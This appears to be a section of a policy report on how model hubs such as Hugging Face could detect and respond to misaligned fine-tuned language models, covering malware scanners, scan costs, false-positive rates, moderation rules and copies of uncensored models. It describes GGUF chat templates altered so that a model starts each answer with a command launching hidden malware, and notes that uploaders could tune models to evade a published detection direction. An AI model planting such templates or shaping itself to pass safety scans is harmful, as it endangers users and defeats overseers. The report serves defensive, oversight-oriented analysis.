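Reese and colleagues recommend several layers of protection for organisations that use AI, including checks on where data and models come from, filters while the model runs, and monitoring for unusual behaviour. A hub can do some of the checks on origin, but the company that runs the model has to do the filtering and monitoring.

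The most useful missing experiment would use a misaligned model built to pass a hub's weight, activation and behavioural checks together. It would measure how much of its misbehaviour the model kept and how many harmless models the same checks flagged. Until someone runs it, the case for layered checks against a determined uploader rests mostly on argument rather than experiments.

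## What hubs scan for now, and what a misalignment check would cost

When an uploaded file changes, Hugging Face already runs several scanners on it and shows users the results. These scanners look for malicious programs, which a misaligned model needn't contain, but a misalignment check could use the same process.

### The existing scanners

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site runs every file in a repository (the folder that holds one upload) through a malware scanner each time the owner commits a change. The scan takes up to a few minutes. Each file then gets a badge marking it as safe or infected, and if any file is unsafe, a message warns visitors. A missing badge means the scan is pending or has failed.

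*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) lists the parts of this system. ClamAV, an antivirus program, checks every file. Another scanner checks files in pickle, a Python format that can run code when loaded, and lists any suspicious modules they would import. A third looks for passwords and access keys uploaders left in by accident. Two outside companies, Protect AI and JFrog, also scan models. In October 2025, VirusTotal announced that it was joining them (VirusTotal, 2025). Users now see its results before they download a file, with a link to a public report if it finds a problem (Neowin, *Open-source AI platform taps VirusTotal to ensure safety of downloads*).

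The outside companies disagree about what to flag. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog explains that code inside a model file is not always malicious, so JFrog's scanner analyses what the code would do. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the intent. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 Guardian had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Because Guardian's rule is so strict, many of those models were probably harmless.

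None of these scanners tests what a model has learned. Many uploaders use safetensors, a format that stores only numbers and can't run code on loading, and a broadly misaligned model in that format could pass all of these scans. Hugging Face's security documentation lists no check of behaviour or activations, and no other hub appears to have announced one. Kaggle, another large hub, doesn't publicly document any malware or pickle scanning, according to Digregorio and colleagues. *State of Open Models in 2026*, from theCUBE Research, predicts that hubs will increasingly need behavioural testing, but it doesn't name a hub that has started doing it.

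### How well the malware scanners work

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested four free scanners on real uploads, including PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses for its own pickle scans. They compared these with their own tool, ModelShield, which runs each model in isolation and records its requests to the operating system. ModelShield found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face in spring 2026. PickleScan caught 56% of the 41, and the other three scanners caught 29%, 80% and 93%. One of the malicious models gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer and reached 108 downloads in three days without any of Hugging Face's scanners flagging it.

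The comparison favours ModelShield, because the 41 models are the ones it had caught. On an older benchmark of 84 malicious files, PickleScan caught 79. ModelShield caught only 47, mostly because many of the files did nothing harmful when they ran. Still, PickleScan's detection rate fell from 94% on the benchmark to 56% on new uploads. Misalignment detectors may also do worse on new uploads, because researchers have tested them almost entirely on models they made themselves.

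A more recent search found an attack that changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious models. All five were in GGUF, a format often used for quantized models. In two of them, the uploader had hidden a Windows program at the end of the file, which the software running the model never reads. The uploader later rewrote the chat template so that the model would begin every answer with a command that extracts and starts the program.

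A weight scan can't detect a malicious template. An activation scan could miss it too, if the hub feeds identical tokens to the derivative and its base model to avoid false differences from formatting. The hub would have to compare the templates separately, and do so again whenever one changes. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in this case the uploader changed the templates only days after posting the models.

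### What a misalignment check would add

Malware scanners can check a file without knowing where the model came from. A misalignment check would first have to identify the base model, using the uploader's description and a comparison of weights. It would then need a misalignment direction and a harmless comparison set for that base. If the hub had not prepared these, it would have to mark the upload as "not checked", because users could easily mistake a missing warning for a pass.

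An activation scan also has to run the model, which can be dangerous because some models work only with Python code that the uploader supplies. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, analysed around 45,000 repositories with such code on five platforms. For an ordinary derivative, the hub can load the uploaded weights into its own trusted copy of the base model's code. For other models, it would need an isolated machine like the ones Ali and Case used. A weight scan avoids this problem as long as the weights are in a format that can't run code.

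The scan should run when someone changes the weights, an adapter or the template, but not when they only edit the description. If the hub stores each model's average activations, it won't need to rerun the model whenever researchers find a better direction. For a model with 48 layers and 5,120 numbers per activation, averages over 20 groups of prompts would take about 10 megabytes at 16 bits per number. A million such models would need about 10 terabytes for the averages, while the models themselves could take thousands of times as much.

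The hub also has to choose a threshold and let uploaders challenge the result. When the hub finds malware, it can identify the infected file and ask the owner to remove it, but misalignment may be spread through billions of weights, and the owner can't tell from a high projection score what to fix. A useful notice would include the questions and bad answers from a follow-up test, the model version, and the settings, so that the owner could repeat the test. An appeal could use new questions and a different judge model, which would help an uploader whose model had failed only because of its blunt tone or a scoring error.

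### The cost of one scan

Running a model on existing text takes about two operations per parameter per token. For 14 billion parameters and 50,000 tokens, the total is

2 × (1.4 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁴) = 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations

That is enough text for 500 prompts of 100 tokens each, or 25 prompts in each of 20 groups. An accelerator (a processor built for this kind of work) would process this text in 3.5 seconds if it sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The assumed rate is four times the one used earlier to estimate training time, but a current accelerator should be able to reach it when it processes many prompts at once.

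Moving the weights takes longer. At 16 bits per weight, the model occupies 28 gigabytes, which would take about 22 seconds to transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. The whole scan would take about 26 seconds and cost about two cents, assuming an accelerator costs $3 an hour. A faster link would help, as would loading the next model while the accelerator processes the current one.

Adapters are much faster to scan than full models. A rank-32 adapter for every attention and MLP matrix in Qwen2.5-14B holds about 138 million numbers, or 275 megabytes, and takes 0.2 seconds to transfer. The hub can keep the base model loaded and swap adapters, so each scan takes about 3.7 seconds, including 3.5 seconds to run the model. A weight scan of the adapter would need only the transfer and some small matrix calculations. But a weight scan of a full model saves little time, because the hub still has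 to read all 28 gigabytes.

### Scaling up to a whole hub

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. Together with Düzgün's count a month later, this suggests that the site gains about 2,800 repositories a day. Many repositories hold image, speech or other models that this check would not cover. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face figures that give 82,506 derivatives of Google's models and imply about 58,000 of Meta's. With the 151,448 derivatives of Qwen's models, the total is about 292,000, so one million is a generous estimate of how many language-model derivatives a hub might have to scan.

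Scanning only widely downloaded models would greatly reduce the work. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the site's August report, attributes 99.2% of all downloads to 1.5% of repositories, or about 49,000 at the site's current size. The table shows how long one accelerator would need to scan each group if every model had 14 billion parameters.

| Models scanned | All full models | All adapters | Data moved for full models |
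|---|---|---|---|
| One million derivatives | 300 days | 43 days | 28 petabytes |
| 151,448 Qwen derivatives | 45 days | 6.5 days | 4.2 petabytes |
| Most downloaded 1.5% of the site | 15 days | 2 days | 1.4 petabytes |
| One day's new repositories | 20 hours | 3 hours | 78 terabytes |

Even the largest job would cost about $22,000 in accelerator time, and ten accelerators could finish it in a month. One accelerator could keep up with everything new on the site. This is comparable to ModelShield, which takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, excluding the download, and can process about 4,856 models a day on one machine.

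The location of the accelerators could matter more than their price. If they were in another company's data centre and the hub paid an assumed five cents a gigabyte to send files there, moving 28 petabytes would cost $1.4 million. A hub should therefore run the scan close to its storage. An outside research group would do better to start with adapters, since a million of them would total about 275 terabytes.

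These estimates assume a model with 14 billion parameters, so they are probably too high for most models. Hugging Face reported in March 2026 that the median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters. But a few uploads are much larger. The largest open model that The AI Wire mentions has 2.78 trillion parameters. At 16 bits per weight, it would take well over an hour to transfer on the same link and would need many accelerators to run.

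Quantized copies could reduce or increase the work of scanning. The hub has 28,531 GGUF versions of Qwen models, nearly all uploaded by people outside Qwen. It can reuse the source model's score for plain copies but has to run the check on the rest. Faisal reports that the hub's 226,310 GGUF repositories hold 2.56 petabytes, or about 11 gigabytes each. Moving them all over one 10-gigabit-per-second link would take about 24 days.

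Preparing the check could cost more than running it. Each base model needs the 24 training runs suggested earlier, which would take about three days for a 14-billion-parameter model at the slower training rate. Fifty such models (an assumed number) would take about 150 days of accelerator time, or $11,000. The hub also needs about 300 harmless models for each base, and has to test their answers to confirm that they are harmless.

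The standard test of eight questions with 150 answers each would produce about 240,000 tokens if an answer averages 200 tokens. Generating them might take one or two minutes. The judge then scores each of the 1,200 answers twice, once for alignment and once for coherence. If it reads 500 tokens each time at $1 per million, judging costs $1.20 and the whole test about $1.30. Confirming 300 harmless models for each of the 50 base models would cost about $19,500, which would bring total preparation to roughly $30,000.

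These estimates leave out engineers' time, failed runs and the work of keeping up with new base models, but they are good enough to show that computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

### Whether to wait for downloads

Scanning only popular models saves money, but the scan may come too late for early users. The hub can't tell that a model is popular until people have downloaded it, and interest in a new model usually peaks almost immediately. Hugging Face's March report says active interest lasts about six weeks on average. A hub that waited for 200 downloads would not yet have scanned the remote-control model that Ali and Case found, which had 108 downloads at the time.

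A rarely downloaded adapter can also matter if someone merges it into a model that becomes popular. The hub could still detect the problem by scanning the popular model against the original base, though merging would weaken the signal.

Adapters cost so little to scan that a hub could check all of them on arrival and wait to scan full models until they reached, say, 50 downloads. It could scan full models from organisations with a large following immediately. Among existing models, it could start with the 1.5% most downloaded. This would leave most repositories unchecked but cover nearly all downloads, at least for base models with a prepared direction.

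### How much a flag is worth

The more difficult problem is the number of false positives. Suppose a hub scans one million derivatives, of which 0.1% are misaligned. Nobody has measured the true share. If the scan detects 90% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it will flag

- 900 of the 1,000 misaligned models
- 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless models

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, or about 8%. In general, if p is the share of misaligned models, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

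share of flags that are correct = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Malware scanning shows the same effect on real uploads. Ali and Case ran the four free scanners on a subset of 10,000 models and inspected by hand the 565 that the scanners together flagged. They confirmed eight of the 565 (1.4%) as malicious. The combined false positive rate of about 5.6% would be tolerable if malicious models were common, but they were so rare that nearly every flag was wrong.

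The hub could raise its threshold, but it would miss more misaligned models. If the scores of harmless and misaligned models follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce detection from 90% to about 70%. About 700 of 1,700 flags, or 41%, would then be correct. To confirm a rate of 0.1%, the hub would also need around 3,000 harmless models for each base, ten times as many as for 1%, and many base models don't have that many derivatives.

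A better solution is for the hub to question every flagged model and warn users only if the model fails this second test too. The next table assumes one million derivatives and a second test that also detects 90% of misaligned models and wrongly fails 1% of harmless ones.

| Share misaligned | Correct flags | False flags | Flags correct after scan | Flags correct after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
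| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 89% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 99% |

In the middle case, 810 misaligned models and about 100 harmless ones would fail both tests. The second round would cost about $14,000, at $1.30 per model tested. Questioning all one million models would cost about $1.3 million. It would find 900 misaligned models instead of 810, but would also wrongly fail 9,990 harmless ones.

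The second test also saves reviewers time. At half an hour each, reviewing all 10,890 flagged models would take about 5,400 hours, or around three years for one full-time employee. Reviewing only the 910 that failed both tests would take about 455 hours.

The 89% figure depends on the optimistic assumption that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. A harmless model that plays a villain might have a high projection score and also give answers the judge marks as misaligned. If 10% of the wrongly flagged models also failed the second test, there would be 999 false warnings, and only 45% of the warnings would be correct.

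The second test can also reject correct flags, because a conditionally misaligned model may pass the eight standard questions. If half of the 900 correctly flagged models passed, the hub would warn users about only 450. The hub should also ask follow-up questions from the prompt group that produced the high score. Testing all 20 groups as thoroughly as the standard questions would cost about $26 per model, but only flagged models would need it.

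The scan will flag some models for faults other than misalignment. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site hosted more than 6,500 models in July with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". If removing refusals also raised the projection score, these models could add thousands of flags. Their tags already show that their safeguards are missing, so the hub could label them separately.

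A large hub could afford to give every new Qwen derivative the standard test, so it wouldn't need the scan for these models. At about 200 new derivatives a day, testing them all would cost around $260 a day, or $95,000 a year. The scan becomes more useful when the hub has a large stock of old models to check or wants to run follow-up tests that are too expensive for every upload.

### A company choosing a few models

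A deployer might compare five models before putting one into a product. If the models came from the same population as the hub's uploads and went through the same scan, a flag would still be correct only 8% of the time. But with a 1% false positive rate, the deployer would expect 0.05 false flags among the five. If a model were flagged, the deployer could spend an afternoon testing it or choose another.

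The company can therefore use a lower threshold. With the same bell curves, a false positive rate of 5% would raise detection from 90% to about 97%. The company would get an average of one false flag for every 20 models, which is worth accepting to catch more of the misaligned ones. At a hub with one million derivatives, the same threshold would produce about 50,000 false flags.

A hub can spread the cost of preparing a direction over thousands of derivatives, but the company would have to pay all of it to check just five. The 24 training runs for a 14-billion-parameter base would cost about $220 in accelerator time, the same as 170 standard behavioural tests. Unless somebody else has already published a direction and a comparison set, the company should probably spend its money on behavioural tests instead.

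A company deploying a fine-tuned model can test models with its own system prompt, documents and typical customer requests, which are more likely than a hub's general list of prompts to contain a cue that triggers misaligned behavior. If the company is commissioning the model, it can also ask for the training data. A hub usually can't do either, but it can protect users who would never run a test themselves.

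A hub could publish the direction, base-model activations and harmless scores for each popular base, so that companies could scan private models too and choose their own thresholds. However, uploaders could use the same files to adjust a model until it passed. Ali and Case assume that malware authors already test their files against known scanners before uploading them. The hub could publish one set of prompts and keep another private for its own scans, but an uploader who reduced the projection on the public prompts might also reduce it on the private ones.

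A company should record the exact version of the weights and chat template it tested, whatever check it uses, and keep using that version. A new commit can change either one under the same model name, as happened with the malicious GGUF files.

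## What hubs do with models judged harmful

Hugging Face has a content policy for harmful uploads and has applied it for several years, but mostly to image models and to language models whose makers advertised what was wrong with them.

### Measures in the content policy

The current policy carries the date 10 April 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archive record that the monitoring service last checked in October 2026. Enforcement often starts with a report from a user. As Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains, the user picks a reason, such as "ethical issue" or "legal issue", and describes the problem, which opens a public discussion. After reviewing a report, staff can take any of these measures, which ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* quotes from the policy:

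- ask the uploader to cooperate or change the content
- "unrank" the content
- add a "Not For All Audiences" tag
- restrict interactions
- remove the content or disable access to it
- suspend or terminate the account

The list is open-ended and doesn't mention gating, which makes users request access or accept conditions before they can download the files. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* includes gating among the steps for models that the community flags as high risk. The company may ask the uploader to gate the model or make it private, and may also make it less visible in the trending tab and in users' feeds.

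The "Not For All Audiences" tag is a mild measure. According to ConductAtlas, visitors see a message and can click through it to the model's page. Any user can propose the tag, but the uploader has to accept it unless staff add it themselves. Suspension is far more severe, because the uploader loses every model and dataset in the account. Uploaders can contest a decision by email and are promised a response, but the policy sets no deadline.

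### Whether the policy covers accidental misalignment

No category in the policy clearly covers a model that became misaligned by accident. The security rules in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* ban content "designed to" disrupt or break into computer systems and content that attempts to generate malicious code. A developer who fine-tuned a model on flawed data didn't design it to do either. Even a model that writes insecure code might not break the second rule, since insecure code leaves a program open to attack but isn't itself malware.

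The rule against harmful or abusive content is broader. As worded in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, it covers content that "harms individuals or groups", which could describe a model that gives dangerous medical advice. But most of its examples, such as hate speech, harassment and sexual content made without consent, involve deliberate abuse.

Hugging Face could instead rely on a clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, that lets it moderate other kinds of content as machine learning advances. The clause is broad enough for the company to act on, but it doesn't define what counts as a violation. Misalignment is a matter of degree, so the maker of a mildly misaligned model, such as the one Gupta and colleagues trained on unpopular tastes, could not tell from the policy whether the model was acceptable.

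### Why a model is harder to moderate than a post

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) argues that models are harder to judge than posts, which a moderator can read, because models are both content and tools. A model may reproduce private or illegal material from its training data, and a hub that judges it as content has to find that material. Other people can also use the model in ways its maker never planned, so judging it as a tool means predicting what they will do.

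The case studies cover three platforms, including GitHub and Civitai. GitHub, which mainly hosts software, had to write rules for hacking tools that both attackers and security researchers can use, and later had to deal with deepfake models. Civitai, a marketplace for image-generation models, struggled with users who copied protected works or made sexual images of real people.

In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model, on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan board known for far-right extremism. The resulting chatbot then posted on the board more than 30,000 times. Kilcher also uploaded the model, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face, which did not yet have a content policy that covered it. Three days later the chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added disclaimers and turned off the features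 that let people try it or deploy it with one click. Staff eventually blocked access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers could have used GPT-4chan to study how to detect toxic speech.

A hub has to test a model with emergent misalignment repeatedly to judge how it tends to behave. The harmful advice doesn't exist until the model writes it, so a moderator has no fixed content to inspect. The model can also give a harmful answer to an innocent question, so harm can occur without any misuse by the user.

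Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) likewise describes models as riskier to assess than static content. The company said then that it preferred uploaders and users to settle conflicts together and would step in only when necessary. That approach works better when users can see the problem, but someone who gets one bad answer from a misaligned model may take it for an ordinary mistake.

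### The record on image models

In May 2025 Civitai changed its rules and deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people. Users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face by July, when a journalist matched them against a list from two University of Zurich researchers. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Hugging Face did not respond to repeated requests for comment.

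A second news site then sent Hugging Face links to the models it had found, and the company removed some but not all of them. In Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a spokesperson said the company was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report any they knew of. The spokesperson didn't answer when asked whether the company also searched for such models itself.

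A year later, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) examined Spaces, which are apps on Hugging Face that run models in the browser. Bouchaud and Semenzin, who work for AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms, used a language model to read the source code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. They found that 3% checked their output for harmful content and none checked what users submitted. They then asked the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

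To measure demand, the team ran its own image-editing Spaces for a week, recording users' requests but returning only an error message. Of 1,081 requests, 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor. A language model also sorted these requests, and people checked only a sample, so the exact figures are less certain than the overall pattern.

The findings drew official attention within days. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Children referred them to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom. In a letter on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face to say by 20 August how many such tools it had removed. The company does not appear to have published a reply. According to the letter,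 Hugging Face had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in developers' use of safeguards, but had said it couldn't technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform.

AI Forensics answered the technical objection on 5 August with a prototype that tests whether an app can produce such images. The update to its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes running the prototype on Spaces and automatically finding offending Spaces. The prototype avoids the difficulty Hugging Face described because it tests each app instead of watching every request. A misalignment scan would have the same advantage, but its results would be harder to interpret because a misaligned model may give only a few bad answers in a hundred, while an undressed picture is an obvious failure.

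Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems intended to make sexual images of people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Bouchaud and Semenzin explain that the ban also covers systems without reasonable safeguards against such use. The ban gives hubs a stronger reason to test image models but does not address broadly misaligned language models.

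### The record on language models

Whether hubs removed a language model seems to have depended on what its makers said about it. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 with "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 and another abliterated GLM-5.3, which users could access only after accepting conditions. Models that other uploaders advertised for cyberattacks also stayed up. The makers of one claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware and keyloggers, which record what a person types. Hugging Face didn't explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

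The removed model's name strongly suggested that it broke the policy's "designed to" rule. GPT-4chan's maker had also been open about its training data. Neither case is evidence that Hugging Face has tested a language model's behaviour and acted on the result. It would have to do so for an accidentally misaligned model with an ordinary name and description.

People also disagree about whether a model without refusals is harmful in itself. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process just turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make the technique possible, felt torn. A hub may find it easier to justify acting against broadly misaligned models, because few users would knowingly choose a model that volunteers dangerous advice.

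### Why copies outlast the original

Removing a model does little if other people have already copied it. In September 2026, 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, published a census of models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed their safeguards. The company searched for telltale words in several languages, listed everything from known producers, and had GPT-5 classify the 17,727 repositories this turned up. The census covers January 2024 to early March 2026:

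| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original model without safeguards | 3,471 |
| Compressed copy | 8,164 |
| Merge | 547 |
| Malicious dataset | 178 |

Each original had an average of 2.4 compressed copies. The most copied producer, huihui-ai, had 192 originals, and other accounts had made about 1,800 copies of them, or more than nine each. These figures are estimates, since GPT-5 probably made some mistakes, and they cover only models that people openly advertise, since the search would have missed models that nobody had labelled.

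If Hugging Face removes an original model, copies remain in other people's accounts and in other formats. Only 24% of the producers also redistribute models, and some redistributors run semi-automatic services that quantize whatever users request. Copies also remain on other sites, such as Ollama, a registry from which users can install and run a model with one command. Of the 1,643 GitHub applications that 10a Labs found using these models, 43% mentioned Ollama in their documentation and 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face.

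Copying is more concentrated than production. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, so a hub could address about half of them by acting on those accounts. The second largest, Triangle104, had 936 copies, and its profile and models have since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs doesn't say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed them. Suspending accounts would be a crude solution, however, because the third account holds more than 26,000 models, and the census counts only 364 of them as copies of models without safeguards.

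New originals also appear quickly. In late 2025, Weidmann's tool Heretic made it possible to remove a model's refusals with a single command. Producers posted about 89 originals a month before the tool's release and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

The census did not cover emergent misalignment, but an accidentally misaligned model could spread in the same way. Nothing in its name would give redistributors a reason to avoid it. When the hub confirms that a model is misaligned, it should also mark the copies and check merges made from it. The methods for tracing a model's ancestry would help it find copies that don't name their source. The hub should also keep a private copy of any original it removes, because it needs the full-precision weights to recognise quantized copies uploaded later.

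The hub can't recall files from Ollama or users' computers. It could publish hashes of the flagged files so other sites could block exact copies, but a newly quantized version would have a different hash. A warning soon after upload would probably prevent more copying than a removal months later.

### Choosing a response to a flag

Existing measures mostly follow a complaint about something people can see. A misalignment scan produces only a probability, so the right response depends on how likely the flag is to be correct and how much damage a mistake would do. Let q be the probability that a flagged model is misaligned, B the benefit of a measure if it is, and C the cost if it isn't. The measure is worth taking if

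B/C > (1 − q)/q

In the earlier example, where 0.1% of uploads were misaligned, about 8% of the scan's flags were correct. A measure based on a flag alone would then have to help a misaligned model's users at least 11 times as much as it would harm a harmless model's uploader and users. A private notice could plausibly meet that standard, but removal almost certainly couldn't. If the model also fails a behavioural test, the benefit has to be only 0.12 times the harm when the two tests make unrelated mistakes, or 1.2 times when they share some mistakes, as in the less favourable version of the example.

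Displaying the raw score is easy but not very helpful. Most users wouldn't know how to interpret a standardised score of 3.4, and they might take a low score as proof of safety, even though a conditionally misaligned model can score low. A public score would also let an uploader post one variant after another and keep the one with the lowest score.

A notice to the uploader is a better first step, because a developer who didn't know about the problem may want to fix it. The hub can send the notice privately while it runs the behavioural test, so an uploader whose model was wrongly flagged has to do little more than read a message. The hub shouldn't use its ordinary reporting system, since that would open a public discussion about a model that is probably harmless. Some uploaders won't respond. In the 10a Labs census, 61% of producers had published only one model, and such uploaders may never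 check their accounts again. So the hub shouldn't wait for an answer before warning users about a model that has failed the behavioural test.

The warning should describe the finding, for example that the model gave harmful answers to 60 of 1,200 ordinary questions, and link to those answers so users can decide whether the fault matters for their purpose. The "Not For All Audiences" tag would be a poor substitute because it suggests adult content and doesn't identify the fault. A developer whose software downloads the files directly may also never see the tag's message, which appears on the website. The hub should also put the warning in the data that download tools read.

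Gating a model requires developers to accept conditions before they can download its files. This may break existing users' automated downloads. It gives limited protection against copying, because anyone who accepts the conditions can post an ungated copy. Gating seems most suitable for a model that often gives dangerous advice but has some legitimate use.

Removal should be the last resort for accidental misalignment. It breaks products that depend on the model, leaves existing copies in circulation, and prevents other people from checking the hub's judgement. Removal is easier to justify given separate evidence of sabotage, such as a planted backdoor, or when the uploader keeps removing the warning or presents the model as safe after seeing the test results.

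Mistakes would harm uploaders even if the hub didn't remove their models. A small company could lose customers over a public warning, and it couldn't easily prove the warning wrong, because no finite test can show that a model never misbehaves. A developer who fine-tunes models to play game villains might receive several false flags because the models share a style. The hub shouldn't count unconfirmed flags towards suspending an account, because a suspension could take down all of that developer's models.

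### Researchers who publish misaligned models

Some of the models that a good scan should flag are on hubs for research, including the published ones that Nadaf and others studied. Removing them would make scans harder to build, and a second behavioural test wouldn't prevent their removal, because they are misaligned.

Hubs could let researchers declare a model organism when they upload it and state what fault it has. The declaration would replace the notice to the uploader, but hubs should still warn users and gate the most harmful models. Otherwise anyone could avoid a warning by saying a model is for research. Hubs should also attach the declaration to copies and merges of the model, since their users may not know about the original experiment.

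### Giving reasons for a decision

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services of any size to explain many of these decisions to the uploader. It covers removal, account suspension and reduced visibility in rankings. It probably covers gating too, since gating restricts access to the files. A displayed score or warning might not count, unless the hub also uses it to rank the model lower. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a study of sexual deepfakes of politicians, criticizes the Act because its strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms and it sets no fixed deadline for removing banned material.

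The explanation has to include the facts behind the decision, whether automated tools detected the content or made the decision, and how the uploader can challenge it. A projection score alone would give the uploader few facts, which is another reason to run a behavioural test before restricting a model.

The hub must also name the law or policy rule that the model breaks and explain why it applies. Hugging Face already publishes the takedown notices it receives from outside parties, but not its reasons for treating similar cyberattack models differently. For accidental misalignment, Hugging Face would have to cite either its vague rule on harmful content or its clause on new developments in machine learning. Adding a specific rule first would be fairer, if it states the test questions, the scoring method and the rate at which each measure applies.
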